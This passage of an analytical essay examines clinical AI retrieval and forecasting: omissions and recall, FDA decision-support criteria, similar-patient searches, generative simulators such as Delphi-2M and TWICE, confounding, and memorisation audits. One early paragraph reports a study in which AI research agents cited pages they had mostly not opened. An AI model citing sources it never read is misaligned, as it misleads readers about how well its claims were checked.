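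*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) describes verification rates as low but gives no figure. By contrast, in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% of those who answered the question said they always check a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. But the survey was about references in academic papers, and people may overstate how careful they are. They may also check only that the paper exists.

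AI research agents often cite pages they haven't opened, which readers may not expect. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often agents opened the pages they cited. Depending on the dataset, OpenAI's Luna opened 9–19% of them and Sol opened 16–30%. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1–3.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2–2.3%. The agents mostly cited from search results, which can include the relevant passage, so an unopened page isn't necessarily a bad source. But if the reader doesn't open it either, nobody has checked whether the rest of the page changes the meaning of that passage.

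### Omissions leave nothing to click

Roberts and colleagues argue that omissions are the more serious problem for tools that search a patient's own record, for example to summarise the history of a disease. A doctor can discover a false statement in the summary by following its link to the source note. But if the summary leaves out a drug allergy, the doctor would not find it even by opening every linked source. The only complete check is to read the whole record, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

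The summary may omit the allergy because the search didn't return the note about it, or because the language model left it out. A doctor could find the second kind of omission by comparing the summary with the retrieved notes, but that comparison wouldn't reveal a note the search never returned.

Researchers measure omissions with recall, the share of relevant items that a system finds:

recall = relevant items found / all relevant items

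Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant, and anyone can calculate it by reading what the system returned. Recall, the share of relevant items that are returned, is harder to calculate because someone has to know how many relevant items exist. Suppose a record has 2,000 notes, 20 of them relevant, and the system returns 15 of the 20 and nothing else. Precision is 100% and recall is 75%, but a user who sees only the 15 notes can't know about the other five.

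The standard solution is to run several search systems, pool their top results and have people judge only those. In the example, suppose the pool contains 16 relevant notes, including the 15 that the system found. The system's recall then appears to be 15/16, or 94%, because none of the search systems found the other four. Roberts and colleagues therefore say that, in a large collection, researchers can get only a rough upper limit on recall.

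Reading a random sample of the remaining notes would be a weak check for missing notes. Someone who read 200 of the 1,985 notes that the system did not return would have only about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five missing notes. If the sample contained no relevant notes, the reader could be 95% confident only that there were no more than 28 among the rest. A hospital could estimate a tool's average recall more precisely by pooling many patients' records, but a doctor could not use that average to determine whether the summary of a particular patient's record is complete.

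Doctors may not be looking for omissions. In an ongoing interview study by the paper's lead author, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucination as a concern. None had seriously considered omission until the interviewer brought it up, but all then agreed it was a significant concern. The sample is small, and it is easy to agree with an interviewer who has just described a danger. It is still plausible that the clinicians hadn't considered omission, since a missing statement, unlike a false one, usually can't be shown to anyone. Pathologists also passed virtual kidney stains with missing nuclei, even though the omission was visible in principle.

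Omission also affects similar-case search, where a shorter list is easier to use but more likely to leave out the right answer. If an archive holds one example of a rare disease and the search ranks it 40th, a doctor who sees only the top five results has no reason to think of that disease. The pathologists who helped to design SMILY wanted protection against this. One wanted a "safety net" that would show what else the tissue could be, so SMILY can group results by diagnosis. The layout in the skin study always showed examples of all seven diagnoses, so it could not leave one out. Yet it didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it gave people too much to compare.

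Better technology may reduce omissions. Language models can read much longer inputs than they once could, and if a patient's whole record fits in the input, the system doesn't need a search that might miss a note. When the record is too long, better embeddings should help the search find the relevant notes.

Roberts and colleagues accept that longer inputs will reduce omissions, but they expect the problem to persist because records are growing as hospitals share more data, and reading everything is slow and expensive. They also argue that core search methods improve more slowly than language models do. They cite a 2020 competition to search COVID-19 research, in which a basic system from the 1960s won the first round. But modern methods were clearly better by the third round, when developers had data to tune their systems, which weakens the example.

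Long inputs seem likely to solve much of the search problem for patients with short records, but they don't guarantee that the model will mention everything important in those records. It is also unclear how much harm omissions cause now. Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of their effects in clinical AI tools, and they point out that such a study is hard to do because recall is hard to measure. Their claim that omissions will become the main limit on these tools is therefore a forecast, but the claim that users have more trouble catching omissions than false statements is well supported.

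### The FDA's rule on independent review

US law gives some weight to a doctor's ability to check software. Since 2016, it has excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

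1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

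The fourth criterion resembles premise 5. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests. The software should also alert the user to missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review this information. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can lead people to follow bad advice or miss something the software didn't flag.

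Software that analyses images is not exempt just because users can inspect the evidence. The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images or patterns, and the FDA counts pathology and dermatology images as medical images. A system that computes an embedding of a slide to find similar slides would therefore seem to fail this criterion. Systems that search with a patient's DNA sequence would probably fail it too, because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns.

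Some software that searches text can qualify. The FDA's examples include programs that match a patient's diagnosis and other medical information to guidelines or published research. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report with a single recommended diagnosis, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software produced the findings itself by analysing the image, it would remain under FDA oversight.

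The distinction comes from the law, and according to the guidance, the FDA has regulated products that analyse images and signals as devices for many years. The distinction also makes practical sense, because a doctor can read a guideline and check whether the patient meets its conditions, but can't tell from looking at two similar slides why a network matched them or whether a better match ranked lower. An image search tool that counts as a device can still be sold, but the developer may need FDA clearance or approval first.

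The fourth criterion is still a weaker test than premise 5, because it concerns whether the software is intended to make review possible. It does not require proof that doctors do the review or catch errors when they do, though the FDA says some developers may need to test this with users.

The FDA also says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". When a tool searches a long patient record, nobody can fully verify that it has omitted nothing material without reading the record. The software can warn users about a laboratory result it can tell is absent, but not about one that is in the record and that its search overlooked.

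## Forecasting a patient's course from similar patients

A forecast concerns something that hasn't happened, so nobody has measured it, and a retrieval system can't find it however well it searches the patient's record. At most, the system can return the measured outcomes of other patients, so premise 1 of the argument for retrieval guarantees very little about the patient in front of the doctor.

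A system can forecast a patient's course from health records in two main ways. It can find similar past patients and report what happened to them, or it can use a generative model to simulate the patient's future many times and count how often an event occurs. Both produce a frequency, such as 12 of 40 real patients or 15 of 50 simulated futures. Simulated futures aren't fabrications if the system presents them as simulations rather than as observations, but the forecast can still be inaccurate.

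### What happened to 40 similar patients

A 2014 proposal known as the "Green Button" would have let doctors ask this question from inside a hospital's record software. In later consultation services, specialists ran the search and wrote up the results. Epic, whose software many hospitals use, has built similar-patient tools on Cosmos, its pool of records from many health systems. The basic method has four steps:

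1. The doctor chooses an outcome and a period, such as readmission within a year.
2. The system searches the archive for patients who were once in the same situation. The date on which they were becomes their starting date.
3. It judges similarity using only what their records contained on that date, since later entries would give away the outcome.
4. It follows each patient from the starting date and reports how many had the event.

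Suppose 12 of 40 similar patients had the event, which is 30%. Another 40 patients with the same underlying risk would probably give a somewhat different number. A common 95% interval for a share *p* among *n* patients is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

with *z* = 1.96. Here it runs from about 18% to 45%, so the doctor can say that the risk is substantial but not much more.

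Reporting only the nearest patient's outcome would be worse, as it is with a single nearest slide. When the risk of an event is 30%, that outcome would be the wrong forecast 42% of the time, while always predicting "no event" would be wrong 30% of the time. These systems therefore report outcomes for groups of similar patients, so "30%" summarizes their records, much like an average of gene profiles.

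The doctor could ask for closer matches, but each new requirement shrinks the group. The table assumes that the share of patients with the event stays at 30%.

| Patients must match on | Patients found | With the event | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, sex and main diagnosis | 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |
| Also kidney function and other diseases | 40 | 12 | 18% to 45% |
| Also current drugs and recent test results | 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |

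Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many patients, but each new matching requirement leaves fewer. If half of the remaining patients meet each requirement, 15 requirements reduce a million patients to about 30. A similar problem makes close weather matches rare.

The narrow interval in the first row is not necessarily better, because it accounts only for sampling error and not for how the patient differs from the group. If this patient has failing kidneys and a true risk of 50%, the data from the 400 loosely matched patients yield a precise estimate of the risk for people unlike this patient.

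### How a model simulates a patient's future

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, the best-known generative model of this kind. It was trained on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Delphi-2M resembles a language model, but its tokens are diagnoses, each with the patient's age at the time. The training histories also contain "no event" markers, about one every five years, so that the model can update its risk estimates during long healthy periods.

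Given a patient's history, the model computes a rate *λᵢ* for each possible next event *i*, which is either one of 1,256 diagnoses or death. If the rates add up to *Λ*, the average wait until the next event is 1/*Λ*, and the chance that the next event is *i* is *λᵢ*/*Λ*. Suppose only two events were possible, diabetes at 0.03 per year and a heart attack at 0.02. The total would be 0.05, so the average wait would be 20 years, and diabetes would come first 60% of the time. To generate one possible future, the system draws a random wait and a random event, adds them to the history, computes new rates and repeats.

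Delphi-2M had an average AUROC of about 0.76 for the next diagnosis (0.5 is chance) and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Without retraining, it reached 0.67 in data on 1.9 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the usual risk scores, but predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker.

A single simulated future poorly predicts what will happen to someone. Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future from age 60 for each of more than 63,000 people. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% when they used only age and sex. Yet across the whole group, the simulated rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, so the method is valuable for counting outcomes over many simulated futures.

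Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, applied this approach to intensive care. Their model, also called TWICE, learned from 127,332 patients in one Massachusetts health system. Its tokens include test results, drug orders and ventilator settings, with further tokens for the time between them. For each patient, it generated 50 futures from the record of the stay so far. The predicted risk of an event is

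futures in which the event occurs / futures in which the outcome is known

On 19 prediction tasks, TWICE had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional configurations trained on those tasks. TWICE was better at predicting who would soon need a ventilator and worse at predicting death. Its probabilities were also less accurate. They differed from the observed frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 for the conventional model.

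The system can always narrow the interval by simulating more futures. If 15 of 50 futures contain the event, the 95% interval is 19% to 44%, nearly as wide as for the 40 real patients. With 1,500 of 5,000, it would be 29% to 31%. But extra futures only give a more precise estimate of the probability the model assigns. They don't show whether the model is right, so a doctor shouldn't read the narrow interval as if it came from 5,000 patients.

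Neither study compares its model with a full similar-patient search, but both include a crude version of one. The age-and-sex baseline for Delphi-2M amounts to matching patients on two features. Lyu and colleagues also predicted the diagnoses that a hospital stay would end with, using a rule that matched patients on one feature, whether the diagnosis was already in their record. The rule's prediction was the frequency of the diagnosis among past patients with the same answer. It had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.717 for TWICE, although TWICE did better on a measure that gives more weight to finding uncommon diagnoses. For diagnoses not yet in the record, the rule gave every patient the same estimate, while TWICE had an AUROC of 0.693. Simple matching can evidently be hard to beat when one fact in the record carries most of the information.

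Newer models use much more data. Lyu and colleagues describe one called Curiosity, trained on the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos, that generally matched or beat conventional models on 78 tasks. Cosmos now supports both similar-patient searches and simulation.

### Which past patients count as similar

A search for similar patients can compare embeddings of their histories or measure how many entries match exactly. Jaccard similarity, which Idoko and colleagues also used to filter X-ray reports, is a common measure of exact overlap. It divides the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both records. If one patient has sepsis, diabetes and kidney failure, and another has septic shock, diabetes and kidney failure, they share two of four distinct entries and score 0.5.

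*Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding similar patients, by embeddings and by exact overlap of the diagnoses, procedures and drugs from the last two visits. A language model received the patient's own history and information on five similar patients, then predicted whether the patient would die or, in a separate task, return to hospital within 15 days. Exact overlap gave the best results, with macro-averaged F1 scores of 0.883 for death and 0.794 for readmission, compared with 0.880 and 0.791 for embeddings.

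The researchers suggest that embeddings place related conditions too close together. For example, sepsis and septic shock are closely related, but septic shock is much more likely to kill. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a gap of 0.003 is too small to support it. They report only that their main variants' scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.06 between runs, which could be many times the gap. Exact overlap also did slightly worse than embeddings when it used only the last visit, and it has the opposite weakness of treating two codes for nearly the same condition as unrelated.

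Using similar patients at all seemed to matter more than how the system chose them. On an older dataset, removing the similar patients lowered the score for predicting death from 0.820 to 0.753 and for predicting readmission from 0.871 to 0.805.

Patients who match today may also have different histories. One person's kidneys may have worked at half capacity for ten years, while another's lost half their function since last spring. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically that when the past affects the rate of change, a forecast that uses it can be more accurate than one based only on the current state. The paper's generative model, which uses the history, predicted future record entries better than comparable models without it. A similar-patient search can include the history too, but fewer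 patients will then match closely.

A returned patient may not be real. *MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical assistant with an archive of 36,000 cases. Half come from a program that simulates patients, and the other half are real intensive care records that software rewrote into a standard format. The researchers disclose this, but a doctor who reads "similar patient" on a screen would naturally assume that the person existed. The simulated half therefore fails premise 1, and the rewritten half fails premise 4, which requires unaltered records.

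### Why real outcomes can mislead

Doctors choose treatments for reasons, and those reasons affect the outcomes. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones, and doctors mostly give it to severe cases:

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
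| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, but a search that ignores severity would make it look deadly, even though every death in the table is real. This is confounding by indication. Matching on severity solves the problem if severity is in the record, but it often isn't, because a doctor may have chosen the treatment based on how the patient looked.

Generative models learn from the same records and have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a drug order into a patient's record and simulating what followed. For patients with too much potassium in their blood, the standard treatment insulin raised the simulated chance that the next reading would be below a set level by 1.8 percentage points. But potassium chloride, which adds potassium, also raised it by 1.3 points. In all four situations where they tested a treatment with the opposite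 effect, that treatment failed to make the simulated patients worse.

The cause appears to be the records rather than the simulation. The researchers also estimated the effects with two standard statistical methods, which did no better. With one, insulin appeared to *reduce* the chance of a lower potassium reading by 11 points. The other could use only 113 hospital stays in which doctors might have chosen either option, and its estimate was very uncertain. A similar-patient search in these records would have the same shortage of fair comparisons.

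TWICE did better on side effects, which are rarely the reason for ordering a drug. It correctly predicted that insulin makes low blood sugar more likely, and a stomach drug that should have no effect on these measurements barely changed them. Confounding also does less harm when a doctor only wants to know how the patient will probably fare under ordinary care, which the past patients also received, but it becomes serious when the doctor uses their outcomes to choose a treatment.

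One remedy is to analyse the records as if they came from a particular randomised trial, with the same entry rules and starting point, and to compare the result with the real trial if one exists. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, recommends this kind of validation. TWICE did poorly on one such check. In a trial of COVID-19 patients on ventilators, the steroid dexamethasone cut the death rate by 36%, but in TWICE's simulation it cut the risk of dying in hospital by only 5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulation differed from the trial in several ways, including the outcome and the period.

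Old outcomes also become misleading when care changes, as it did with dexamethasone. If 40% of ventilated patients died before doctors used the drug, roughly 28% would die with it. The outcomes of 40 patients retrieved from the first months of the pandemic would therefore greatly overstate a current patient's risk of death, even if all 40 matched that patient perfectly.

This problem is worse for long-term forecasts. Anyone whose five-year outcome is known was in the patient's situation at least five years ago, when treatment may have been different. A simulation model can partly avoid this by learning from recent patients what tends to happen over one year, then chaining five such years together. But the chained forecast is right only if the model has captured how each year depends on the earlier ones.

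Patients also disappear from records when they move away or change hospitals. Suppose 12 of the 40 patients had the event and another 10 left before the year was over. The share of patients who had the event is 30% if none of those 10 had it and 55% if all of them did. Dropping them from the group gives 12 of 30, or 40%. Which figure is closest to the true share depends on why they left, and the archive often doesn't contain the reason.

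Only living people, mostly between 40 and 70, could join the UK Biobank, so nobody in it died young. Gaps in its data also affected Delphi-2M. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates that were on average ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of it to missing hospital data, which made some participants look healthy. They warn against interpreting the model's patterns as causes.

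Simulated patients can drop out too. TWICE stops simulating a patient's future when it reaches a maximum length. With the shorter of two limits, only 58% of futures lasted long enough to show whether the patient would die in hospital, and these were mainly the futures of patients who soon died or went home. Doubling the limit raised the figure to 70% and made the predictions of death more accurate. This problem is easier to fix than missing patients because it only takes more computing time.

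### Clinicians' ratings of simulated patients

In some studies, clinicians judge whether simulated patients look realistic. *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) generated records of patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Four clinicians rated records for ten scenarios, such as sudden oxygen loss or kidney injury, on five questions. Average scores ranged from 3.68 out of 5, for whether the record matched the requested scenario, to 4.20, for whether it was physiologically possible.

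Pairs of clinicians gave the same score between 38% and 53% of the time, depending on the question, but random scoring could produce similar agreement. If all four had picked 3, 4 or 5 at random, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, any two would have agreed 44% of the time, and the average and spread of scores would have been similar to those reported. The reported scores cover only generated records, so there are none for real records to compare them with. In a separate test of the model that produced those records, software correctly told real records from generated ones about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

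The larger problem is that the clinicians rated plausibility, which doesn't establish accuracy, since recovery and death can both be plausible futures for the same patient. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of such simulators, warns that they make it easier to produce courses of illness that look plausible but aren't clinically valid.

Comparing simulations with what actually happened is more informative. Lyu and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between the kinds of event in a patient's real next day and in a simulated one. The average was 0.53, about the same as between two simulations of the same patient, but 0.28 when the simulation was for a different patient. By this rough measure, TWICE's simulations were specific to the patient, and the real day looked like another simulation of that patient.

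### Exposing patients and memorising them

An archive that returns records verbatim shows one person's medical history to another person's doctor. Removing names helps less than it may seem to, because a few facts can single someone out. Take an archive of a million people and someone who knows a patient's sex, year of birth and two unrelated diagnoses that each affect 1% of people. If birth years are spread over 80 years, the expected number of other people who match is

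1,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/100 × 1/100 ≈ 0.6

Someone searching for a particular patient will often find only that patient's record, and can then read the rest of it. A hospital can restrict who may search and log every search, but the details needed to judge whether a record is a good match also make the patient identifiable.

Reporting only "12 of 40" protects patients better, though not completely. If a user adds a requirement that excludes just one man they know, and the answer changes to 11 of 39, the user learns that he had the event. Refusing to report on small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are fairly large. Reporting only the count also keeps the doctor from checking whether the 40 patients were really comparable, which was the main reason for trusting real cases. Privacy therefore conflicts directly with premise 5 in similar-patient forecasts.

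A generative model may have memorised some patients' records, even though it doesn't show them. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested such a model by giving it part of a training patient's record, with direct references to a sensitive condition removed. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the simulated continuations. When they gave the model only basic facts such as age and sex, they flagged nobody. When they gave it the first 50 entries, they flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition. About 72% of those patients had one, but they were only 11% of all the patients who did.

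Most of this could be ordinary inference. For example, one flagged patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, which reasonably suggests HIV. In a more worrying case, the model predicted alcohol abuse from little more than a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat that as possible memorisation, although falls can suggest heavy drinking.

To separate memory from inference, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, added a random label, A or B, to the end of each training record. Nothing about a patient's health predicts a coin toss, so a model can do better than chance only by remembering the patient. They trained a model on 228,508 patients and measured how well it recovered the labels:

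| Model and patients | AUROC for the random label |
|---|---|
| Full model, training patients | 0.549 |
| Full model, other patients | 0.500 |
| Model overfitted to 1,000 patients, training patients | 1.000 |

The full model retained a little information about its patients as a group, but rarely enough to identify anyone's label with confidence. The overfitted model shows that the test would have detected strong memorisation. In a second test, the researchers gave a model the shortest opening part of a record that no other training patient shared. The model predicted depression in 16.4% of the continuations for depressed patients in the training data and 16.8% for depressed patients outside it, so training on someone's record didn't make it more likely to predict their diagnosis.

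These results are reassuring for models trained on many patients, but they cover only a few kinds of attack, and an average can hide a few patients whose data a model has memorized. They are worrying for small hospitals and rare diseases, where a model may have only a thousand patients to train on.

Another option is to show evidence from the patient's own record. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts outcomes such as a later diagnosis of ADHD and supports each prediction with quotations from the child's record, which software checks word for word. The doctor can inspect the quotations without opening anyone else's file. The quotations show that the facts behind the prediction are real, but not what happened to other children with the same facts.

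### Keeping forecasts up to date

When care changes, a hospital can update its archive almost immediately. It can add a new patient by storing the record and computing its embedding, or just its list of entries if the search uses exact overlap. It can filter out everyone treated before a certain year. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the record, and the next search won't return it. The main exception is changing the embedding network, which requires processing every record again.

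A generative model usually needs retraining, but for models of this size that doesn't take long. TWICE took about 32 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so a hospital could retrain it every month. Stibbe and colleagues allowed four days for theirs. Models trained on 100 million patients will take far more compute. TWICE's input includes the year of admission, which lets it partly account for changes in care, but it can't account for a treatment introduced after its training data end.

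Deletion is harder because removing a patient from the training data doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them. The random labels show that the model does learn something from individual patients, even if only a little. The straightforward solution is to retrain the model without that patient.

Running the model also takes computing time. TWICE needs about 12 seconds per patient for 50 futures, fast enough to refresh the forecasts for a whole intensive care unit every few hours. The checking that should follow retraining is probably a greater burden than the computing. A new version can be better on average but worse for some patients, so the hospital has to repeat its tests before doctors rely on it. An archive also needs checks after large changes, but adding one record affects only the searches that return it, and anyone with access can see which searches those are.
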